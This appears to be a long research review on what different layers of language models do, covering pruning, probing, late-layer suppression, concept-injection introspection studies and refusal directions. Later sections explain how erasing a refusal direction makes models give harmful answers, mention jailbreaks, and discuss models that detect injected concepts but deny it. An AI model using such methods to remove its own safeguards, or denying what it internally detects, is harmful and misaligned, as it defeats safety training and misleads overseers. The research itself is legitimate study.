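If late layers only refine the output, developers could perhaps make a model smaller and faster by deleting some of them, which is called layer pruning. In 2024, Men and colleagues removed the layers whose output was most similar to their input. Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of some models with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but the models got worse at maths.

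Similar states are weak evidence that a layer is unnecessary, because the residual stream is a running sum. In the example with contributions at right angles, the cosine similarity between the states after 20 and 21 layers is √(20/21) = 0.98, even though layer 21 added something entirely new. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out the consequence for a whole network. Let ρ(k) be the average similarity, measured by CKA, between layers that are k apart in an L-layer model. Their score is

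D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D equals L if the layers' states are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For a model in which every layer adds unrelated information, D is 2L/(L + 1), which is only 1.94 for 32 layers. A score near 2 therefore doesn't mean that the model uses only two layers.

Fifteen of sixteen real models scored 20 to 44 percent below this reference value, mostly because their layers' contributions resembled one another. The gap depended more on model family than on size. It was 40 to 41 percent in three sizes of OLMo-2 and 23 to 28 percent in five sizes of Pythia. Gahtan and colleagues do not treat the gap as proof of wasted depth.

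Later pruning studies found damage that multiple-choice tests miss. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned them on answers from the unpruned originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63 percent on tasks that required a written answer. When the researchers retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning.

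The accumulation of small errors over long answers explains only part of the damage from pruning, because accuracy also fell on problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Averaged over three model families, pruning cut accuracy on these problems from 72.5 to 29 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to only 51.1 percent. A pruned model could set up a word problem correctly and then write 32 × 6 = 364.

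*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing even a few layers can wipe out the gains models normally get from longer reasoning. The pruned models checked their work less often and repeated themselves, but their performance on knowledge tasks remained stable.

### The same layer can look idle or essential

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the listed answers, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. Comparing probabilities is more forgiving because the correct option only has to outrank the other listed options, and the model may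 still be unable to produce it unaided.

Song and colleagues also compared tasks. In Llama, looking up a value in a list of key-value pairs depended almost entirely on the first few layers, and removing one of them could lower accuracy by up to 80 points. In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal hurt performance on GSM8K maths problems included 6, 23 and 35, and the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. They conclude that models retrieve knowledge mainly in shallow layers and reason mainly in deeper ones.

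This comparison partly mixes the effect of the task with the effect of the scoring method, because the lookup task was scored by likelihood and GSM8K by written answers. On MathQA, a maths test scored by likelihood, removing a layer lowered the score by at most about 8 points, although the damage extended into the middle layers.

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because models wrote out answers to both maths and trivia questions. Removing the most important layers cut maths accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. On trivia, apart from the first layers, no single layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10 to 30 percent. The task therefore matters even when the scoring method is similar, though trivia answers are also much shorter.

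Bouwens trained probes to recognise 16 kinds of task from the layer states of four chat models, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In all four models, the probes could recognise some kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, at earlier layers than others. The models differed in their late layers, where probe accuracy fell in Mistral-7B.

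The order in which categories became readable across the layers changed considerably depending on how Bouwens scaled the activations. The correlation with the default order was 0.29 for unscaled activations and 0.10 when every activation vector had the same length. With 215 prompts, about 13 per category, the data support a rough division into early, middle and late layers, but not a ranking of individual layers.

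### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

Probes can also test whether representations become steadily more abstract with depth. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) used three levels of abstraction. The simplest was a property of one object, such as whether an apple is edible. The next was a relation between two objects, such as whether a church and an organ belong together. The most abstract was an analogy between four objects, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

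In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the results mostly followed the expected order. Probes for single objects worked best at layers 2 to 7, probes for pairs at layers 8 to 12, and probes for analogies at layers 10 to 15.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, probes for pairs and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and again at layers 25 to 33, and did worse in between. This pattern was clearest in what the attention and MLP blocks added to the residual stream. The second peak lies at 31 to 41 percent of the model's depth, close to where probes for pairs peak in the small model. The first peak, at 15 to 20 percent, has no counterpart in the small model.

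Tests on longer texts suggest a possible explanation. Bogdan put about 100 words of filler after the objects and read the model's state at the last word. Probes could still recover information about the objects, but they worked best in deeper layers than before. In the large model, this information began to rise during the dip between the two peaks and was strongest near the second. Bogdan speculates that the model first computes a local relation and then revises it using wider context, or that two processes run in parallel.

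Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the study compared only two models, and the larger one had also gone through instruction training. In the second half of the large model, probe accuracy on the attention outputs also zigzagged from one layer to the next. Random noise can produce a zigzag, but the same layers tended to be high or low across different experiments, which suggests the pattern is real.

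### Late layers can change how syntax is represented

Early work on BERT, a language model from 2018, suggested that networks process grammar first and meaning later, much like a traditional language-processing pipeline. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to grammatical information after the middle layers. The study used Greek, where case endings show who did what, so "Anna saw the dog" and "Saw Anna the dog" can mean the same thing. Its main model was a 32-layer Greek version of Llama.

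From the early layers onwards, probes could distinguish the two word orders, though they did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance at the end. The researchers then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers. Its AUROC there was below 0.5, so it tended to rank the two word orders the wrong way round. If the late layers had simply lost the information, the AUROC should have been close to 0.5. The probe weights also changed sign around layer 22, so features that indicated the less usual order before that point indicated the standard one after it.

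Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode syntax towards the standard order. Their late-layer probe classified 99.3 percent of the non-standard sentences and 98.0 percent of the standard ones as standard, so it gave nearly every sentence the same label. That could happen merely because the measured features have different typical values in early and late layers. The reversed ranking and the change of sign are better evidence for their conclusion.

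The study covered one construction in one language and did not test whether the recoding affects what the model writes, but it is evidence against the idea that a model finishes processing syntax in the early layers. Information about the input tokens doesn't decline steadily across layers either. According to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), probes identify the input token least accurately in the middle layers, somewhat better in later ones, and worse again near the output.

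### Does post-training move the division?

Nepal and colleagues removed each layer in turn from four versions of each of two models: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and one trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The layers that mattered most for maths were largely the same in all four versions. They were around layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B (82 percent of the way through the model) and at layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B (about halfway through). The pattern also held across five levels of problem difficulty.

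Nepal and colleagues infer that pretraining creates this structure and that later training refines it. Calling these "maths layers" may be too specific, though. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluent text and set up a problem correctly, but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing the same layer from the instruction-tuned version also made it write code with unmatched brackets. The layer may supply something that both arithmetic and coding need.

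Song and colleagues, by contrast, emphasise change, reporting that training Llama on a reasoning model's outputs spread its reasoning ability more evenly across its layers. Removing a deep layer did harm the tuned version slightly less, but removing some early or middle layers still lowered scores by about 60 points in both versions. The two papers therefore differ mainly in how they describe the data.

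*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) supports the view that most of the structure is in place early in training. It measured the importance of individual neurons in two models that replace an ordinary MLP block with many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each token. Supervised fine-tuning changed the neurons' relative importance somewhat, with median correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 between importance before and after. Later stages, including preference optimisation, left it almost unchanged.

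A layer can remain equally important while computing something different, so stable layer importance is compatible with large changes in behaviour, including the loss of refusal. *Represented but misread* (2026) built hybrids from the base and fine-tuned versions of two open models, Apertus and OLMo 2, and tested how sensitively they judged short chats. Fine-tuning had lowered Apertus's score from −0.23 to −0.73. Replacing the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned model with base layers brought the score back to −0.27, so the change depended on early layers. But replacing the first 8 layers of the base model with fine-tuned ones lowered its score only to −0.31, and the full effect appeared only with 16 fine-tuned layers. OLMo 2 improved with fine-tuning, and its hybrids showed a similar asymmetry.

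### What recurs and what varies

The most consistent finding is that removing one of a model's first layers often makes its text incoherent, whatever the task or post-training.

A shift from processing context to forming a prediction is also common. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, describe one in decoder-only models. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found an intermediate phase in several models where the states vary in an unusually large number of independent directions. Probes in this phase detect grammar and meaning well but surface form badly. The phase does not appear in untrained models or on shuffled text, so it must come from learning rather than from stacking layers. Middle layers may also be useful in models other than transformers. Skean et al. (2025), in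 *Layer by Layer*, found that middle layers gave better features than the last layer on 32 text tasks, both in transformers and in state-space models, which process text without standard attention.

The shift is sharper in some model families than in others. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) found an abrupt shift in models of several sizes but a more gradual one in Pythia. Where the shift appears depends heavily on the measure used. How much a layer matters for a task also differs between families, even at the same relative depth. A second peak in abstraction has so far appeared in only one large model.

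The number of layers a model needs can also vary within a single answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that when a factual answer was several tokens long, the first token took more layers to settle than the rest. It also found that early layers tend to predict common words, which later layers replace as they take in more context.

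## Do the last layers suppress what the middle layers have worked out?

The last layers of a language model lower the scores of some tokens that earlier layers favoured. Lad and colleagues found that suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in roughly the last tenth of the layers. A lens sometimes shows an answer that leads for several layers but has almost no probability by the output. Some researchers take such a drop as a sign that the model is suppressing something it has worked out. But lowering scores is an ordinary part of predicting text, and a lens can show a drop when only the coordinates have changed.

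### Why lowering a score can improve a prediction

During pretraining, a model pays a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the early layers push for repeating a word from earlier in the text, and repetition is right half the time. If the model gives the repeated word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, its average penalty is

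0.5 × −ln(0.9) + 0.5 × −ln(0.1) = 1.20

If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.69. A component that lowers the repeated word's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore improves the model, even though the repeated word is correct half the time. It makes the model better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely match how often its predictions come true.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that works this way. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of a second "love". This also helps explain why two heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely in sentences about John and Mary, since the correct name has already appeared in the sentence.

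Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, traced how suppression develops during pretraining. They used sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred the correct name in only 32 percent of these sentences, which is worse than guessing. By the end of training, it was nearly always right.

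Heads that copy the repeated name were already active at step 2,000, but the head that later suppresses it most was not. The suppressing head gave the second "John" about 1 percent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 percent at step 3,000, and 93 percent at the end of training. When the researchers copied this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one in 69 percent of sentences.

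The head is in layer 8 of 12, counting from zero. Its counterparts in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models are in layer 12 of 24 and layer 11 of 16, so suppression isn't confined to the last few layers. These are base models, so suppression doesn't depend on safety training either.

### Correct answers that don't reach the output

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is an early report of correct answers being lost in late layers. The researchers gave models classification problems preceded by examples with wrong labels. Predictions read from a middle layer were often more accurate than the full model's output, partly because attention heads in later layers copied the wrong labels. Although this copying made the answers worse, it followed the pattern in the prompt.

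In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 percent, and the models did little better. Most Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word.

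Even so, probes at the word's last token identified the correct count with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers, including for words that the model miscounted. Accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information had not reached that position.

To see what happened to the rest, the researchers applied the logit lens before and after each block and tracked

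gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the correct answer)

on about 100 questions that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened mostly in the last two layers. The second-to-last MLP block added about 4 percentage points, the last attention block 9, and the last MLP block 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP block accounted for nearly all of the late increase, about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern.

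A widening gap is weak evidence of suppression, though. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 0.05 and the correct "2" a probability of 0.03, with the rest spread over unrelated tokens. If the last layer makes both ten times as likely, they rise to 0.50 and 0.30, and the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20. Probability has moved from the unrelated tokens to the two digits, but the ratio between the digits hasn't changed. The researchers also selected questions that the model answered incorrectly, so a gap had to appear at some layer.

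Activation patching gave more direct evidence. Restoring one attention head in Qwen to its state from a correct run made the correct answer less likely, which suggests the head works against it. (The paper places this head in the final layer but labels it layer 32, although Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.) The study shows that the count is readable and that the last layers favour a wrong answer. It is less clear that the correct count was ever the leading answer.

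### Asking a model about a concept that researchers inserted

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by putting a known concept into the model's state and asking about it. Lindsey (2026) introduced this experiment, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. In the test, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream while Claude read the question and answered it.

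Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials when the injection was at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A report counted only if it came before Claude had written the concept word, because a later report could have been based on Claude's own odd text. The injected vectors did not make Claude answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

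In most trials, Claude failed to report the injection, but the concept sometimes affected its answer. For example, after an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for signs of detection that are present inside a model but don't reach its answer. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers, and nine concepts, including cats, love, death and programming. Each test had three steps:

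1. The model reads a message explaining the experiment and a fixed reply. Meanwhile, the researchers add the concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
2. They remove the vector. Its effects remain in the keys and values that a transformer stores for each token, which attention heads at later tokens can read.
3. They ask whether the model detects an injected thought, start its answer with "The answer is", and record the probability that the next word is "yes".

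The model generates no text while the vector is active, so it can't infer the injection from its own writing. Any effect on the answer must come through the stored keys and values.

With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Logit lens results suggested that the model had detected the injection even though its answers barely changed. Runs with and without an injection began to differ at around layer 48, several layers after the last injected one. The difference peaked at around layers 58 to 62, where the lens gave "yes" a probability close to 100 percent after an injection, and fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

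The researchers next added a document to the prompt. It explained how attention gives a transformer access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while without one it was only 0.8 percent.

These figures also show that the last layers do more than subtract a fixed amount from "yes", since that would have made the injection's effect the same with and without the document. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the injection raised "yes" by about 0.4 without the document and by about 4.4 with it. These values are rough because they come from averaged and rounded probabilities, but the document evidently changed how strongly the injection affected the answer.

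### Did the model detect the injection?

An injection might simply make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with 34 control questions. For plain factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. For matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the change was up to 8 points. For four questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it reached 25.8 points, and under several prompts it was larger than the change for the question about injected thoughts. The injection may therefore affect the model's answers to questions it is unsure about in general. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

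The researchers also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list, shuffling the order between trials. They scored the choices by mutual information:

MI = Σ p(i, j) log₂ [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))]

Here i is the injected concept and j is the model's choice. The score is 0 bits if the choice is independent of the injected concept and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if the model always chooses correctly. The explanatory document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, with the model identifying programming almost every time and death 89 percent of the time, but never cats or bread. This signal also peaked near layer 62 and then fell. Random noise could not lead the model to identify particular concepts, but a concept that persisted in the stored states could, even if the model had not recognised it as an injection.

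Results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates with and without an injection, for which guessing gives 50 percent. The model scored 50.1 percent with the plain description and 69.6 percent with the explanatory document added. It scored 84 percent on a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. The model could answer that question from the presence of the concept alone, without detecting that anyone had injected it. Falsely telling the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as the accurate description, so it probably could not tell what kind of change they had made.

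The late drop also appeared in two larger models, but the effect of the document did not replicate consistently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 percent balanced accuracy with the document. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2 percent without it and 37.9 percent with it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues propose three explanations for the late drop. Post-training may have discouraged the model from claiming unusual abilities. Pretraining may have made such claims unlikely, because AI systems in ordinary text rarely make them. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations and did not intervene on the last layers.

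### A default "no" in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues intervened on the layers after an injection. They injected 500 concepts, mostly at layer 37, into Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model from Google. The model detected about 39 percent of the injections and made no false reports.

They first replaced the output of one block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention blocks had little effect. Replacing the MLP block in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent.

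To look inside the MLP blocks, they used transcoders, separate networks that imitate a block with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each feature f by how much it favoured "yes" over "no":

score(f) = activation(f) × w_f · (u_yes − u_no)

The vector w_f is what the feature adds to the residual stream, and u_yes and u_no are the unembedding vectors for the two answers. The researchers call the 200 features with the most negative scores "gates". Many of the gates were most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger. They were concentrated in layers 45 to 61.

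When the researchers reset the gates to their uninjected values during an injected run, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an uninjected one, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials. The 200 features that most favoured "yes" had almost no effect in either test. Reporting an injection therefore depended more on suppressing "no" than on strengthening "yes".

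Other features, called "evidence carriers", reduce the gates' activity. They are most common in layer 38, just after the injection, and each responds to particular kinds of change. For example, injecting "granite" activates carriers for geological terms, while other carriers respond to interjections in informal text. When the researchers reset all the main gate's carriers to their uninjected values, the gate's activity roughly doubled. There are hundreds of thousands of these carriers, and no small group was essential.

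When the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, the model detected both versions in 23.3 percent of pairs. This is hard to explain if detectable concepts simply push the model towards "yes" along a single direction, because reversing the vector should then push it towards "no".

In Gemma, then, the late layers produce "no" by default rather than cancelling a "yes" that the middle layers have already produced. The model reports an injection only if the evidence carriers reduce the gates' activity enough. Gemma relies largely on other layers to name the concept. When the researchers began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, Gemma often named the right concept, and resetting the gates made it only slightly less accurate.

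Zou, Sun and colleagues found a similar division between detecting and identifying, but earlier in the network, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". In each of three smaller models, a set of 32 attention heads around the middle of the network strongly influenced whether the model named any position. One or two heads in a slightly later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to the outputs they had without an injection, the model answered "none" more often, even when the later heads carried the location.

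The researchers searched for the first group only in selected middle layers, so late layers may also matter. Still, the result shows that a model can fail to report something because of what happens well before the last few layers.

### What post-training changes

The evidence doesn't support the simple hypothesis that base models detect injections and post-training teaches them to deny it. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought in 42.3 percent of trials without one and in about 40 percent of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. Lindsey also found that none of the base Claude models tested could reliably distinguish the two cases.

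Macar and colleagues compared published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B to find which stage of training makes the difference. They subtracted the rate of false reports from the rate of correct ones. The result was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after preference optimisation on pairs of answers, when the model made almost no false reports.

The researchers then trained the supervised version themselves with 5,000 preference pairs, which gave +14.4 points. Training it only on the preferred answer from each pair gave −13.5, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave −21.8. The gain therefore depended on the comparison between answers, not on good examples alone. The subject of the examples mattered much less, since no single type of data was necessary. The researchers don't establish why this kind of training produces the ability. Gemma's gates responded much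 less clearly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training develops this mechanism as well.

Post-training also seems to make models less likely to report what they detect. The researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, the direction in the residual stream that influences whether it refuses a request. At a weaker injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. Four other models gave similar results.

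The increase could come from a lower threshold for saying "yes", with no improvement in the underlying signal. If the evidence for an injection follows a bell curve both with and without an injection, the rates after removal (63.8 percent detection and 7.3 percent false reports) correspond to a separation of d′ = 1.8. With the same separation and a stricter threshold, a model that detected 10.8 percent of injections would make false reports in about one in a thousand trials, close to the 0 percent observed before removal. On this reading, removing the refusal direction mainly made Gemma more likely to report evidence it already had. The gates kept their characteristic response, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

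A small amount of training had an even larger effect. The researchers trained one vector, added to the output of an MLP block, on 8,000 examples of correct reports and denials. At the best layer, it raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not in the training data, with no false reports. They also describe a study by Rivera and Africa (2026) in which fine-tuning with low-rank adapters raised detection to 95.5 percent. That training also weakened refusal, which is another sign that the two behaviours interact.

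However, the effect of post-training varies between models. Lindsey also tested versions of Claude models whose post-training aimed to minimise refusals. Some of these versions made many false reports, while those of Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku told injected trials from uninjected ones better than chance.

### Keeping a concept out of the answer

A model can also hold a concept but not mention it because it has something else to write. In the citrus-fruit experiment, the Jacobian lens readout switched from "orange" to "edly" in the last layers. Claude needed "edly" next to complete "crookedly", so nothing in this case suggests concealment.

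Lindsey measured the same kind of silent concept without a lens, by comparing Claude's state with a concept vector at each layer. In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, a word that Claude had been told to think about faded to the baseline by the final layer. In the Claude 3 models, it remained above the baseline, so this fading doesn't happen in every model. Lindsey suggests that the older models were still inclined to say the word, while the newer ones kept it separate from their output.

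In Claude, avoiding a forbidden word seems to depend on earlier layers than saying it. In the experiment about croissants and the Louvre, removing the "France" vector from early workspace layers interfered with avoiding the word, while removing it from late workspace layers interfered with saying it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid certain concepts and analysed only the answers that complied. At the last token, probes detected the forbidden concept most strongly in the first few layers, then gradually less well. When they averaged the states over all tokens, the concept remained easy to detect through almost the whole network, which is less surprising because the instruction names it. But probes could still detect the concept when the instruction only described it, most strongly at layer 32,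 the last layer, so the model doesn't have to erase a concept to leave the word out of its answer.

Post-training can also add reactions that the model doesn't voice. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer for it with the option it had previously rejected. The Jacobian lens showed a strong "BUT" right after the choice, much stronger than in the base model. Claude still argued for the option in 88 percent of cases.

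### Denial, calibration or a misreading?

The late drop in Qwen could partly be an artefact of the logit lens, which is reliable only if a layer uses the same coordinates as the output. The model's final output does favour "no", but it is uncertain whether "yes" was really ahead at layer 60. Comparing runs with and without an injection rules out the possibility that the lens produces "yes" for every state, but later layers could still be changing how they represent the difference.

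A lens can make information seem to appear or disappear when it was present throughout. In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model had to describe the atmosphere at a big match without naming the sport. At layer 42, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation.

Changing the gates changed what Gemma wrote, so its default "no" is not a lens artefact. But the most important gate is in layer 45 of 62, well before the last two or three layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the gates a plausible counterpart to the drop in Qwen but did not look for gates in Qwen. They also mention that Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Lederman and Mahowald argue, though, that successfully reading out a concept shows only that the effects of steering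 persist, not that the model recognises them. To confirm late suppression in Qwen, researchers would need to change the contributions of its last layers and see whether it began to report injections.

Calibration explains some late suppression well. Copy suppression arises during pretraining and improves predictions, and the letter-counting results show a similar late pattern in base and instruction-tuned models. A default "no" could also be reasonable in ordinary conversation, where nobody injects concepts. But calibration explains the "no" poorly in this experiment, because Qwen was told in the prompt that half the trials would contain an injection. A calibrated model that detected nothing should have given "yes" a probability of about 50 percent, but Qwen gave it 0.2 percent.

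Learned denial fits that result better, and the refusal-direction experiment is the strongest evidence for it. Macar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to prefer answers that affirmed having thoughts and internal states over answers that denied having them, and detection again rose substantially. But denial can't be the whole explanation, since the preference training that brought false reports close to zero also gave OLMo the ability to detect injections.

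The default "no" is easy to weaken, whatever its cause. Adding a document to the prompt, removing one direction and adding one trained vector each produced many more reports of the same kind of injection. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its middle layers contain nothing to report. Prompting does not reliably fix this, because the document that helped Qwen made Llama less accurate.

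## Where does a model recognise a harmful request and produce a refusal?

Removing the refusal direction made Gemma report more injected concepts, but researchers originally found that direction by studying refusal. A refusal takes at least two steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to make declining more likely than answering.

A model can recognise a harmful request without refusing it, or refuse without recognising harm. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past safety training, may get a model to help with a request it still represents as harmful. A model may also refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), which researchers call over-refusal. Methods for locating refusal point to different layers partly because some measure only one of the two steps and others measure a mixture of both.

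### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens that follow the instruction. At layer l and token position i, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

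r_l,i = average of h_l,i over harmful instructions − average of h_l,i over harmless instructions

If the stream held only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones, r would be (4, 0). The second number in r is 0 because both groups have the same average there. The length of r is the distance between the two averages.

This calculation gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that influenced refusal most while changing other behaviour least. When they erased that direction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

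This is good evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but weak evidence about which layers are involved. The researchers erased the direction at every layer at once, so the result doesn't show at which layers refusal depends on it. They added it at only one layer, the one where the intervention worked best, but the model may normally compute a refusal at a different layer.

Some models also had protection that didn't depend on the direction alone. Llama-2's default system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, includes safety guidelines. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80 percent of the requests in a standard test without the system prompt, and to 23 percent with it. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63 and 4 percent. The system prompt made much less difference in Qwen. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did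 not fully explain the contrast between the two families.

Measured refusal rates depend on how researchers count refusals. Arditi and colleagues looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and separately used another model to judge whether each answer was unsafe. An answer that gives only general warnings, for example, can be safe without being an explicit refusal. Lee and colleagues found that similar measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests. In 92 percent of these disagreements, the answer was rated safe but contained no recognised refusal phrase.

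Later papers use the term "refusal direction" for slightly different directions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can take the direction at the end of either the instruction or the reasoning. Two papers may therefore report a refusal direction at different layers because they compare different prompts or use different tokens.

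### More than one direction

More than one direction may control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They optimised directions for their effect on refusal, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests, instead of subtracting one average activation from another.

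The optimised directions had fewer side effects. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Erasing the difference-of-means direction lowered the score to 52.8, compared with 56.7 for the optimised one. The difference of means therefore seems to pick up some information that has little to do with refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found whole regions in which every direction influenced refusal. They describe these regions as cones:

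cone = all vectors λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

The vectors b_1 to b_N are at right angles to each other. With b_1 = (1, 0) and b_2 = (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 1) but not (3, −1), because a negative amount of b_2 would work against refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions.

Several directions could each look like the only one that controls refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b is above 1.5, where a and b are the strengths of two directions. A harmful request gives a = b = 1, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. Erasing either direction lowers the total to 1, and the model no longer refuses. A harmless request gives a = b = 0, and adding 2 along either direction makes the model refuse. Each direction therefore passes both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, although the model relies on two.

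Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. If a later layer computes one direction partly from the other, erasing the earlier one also weakens the later one, so they are not separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected across the layers when researchers intervene on the others. They found several, which is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than right angles alone.

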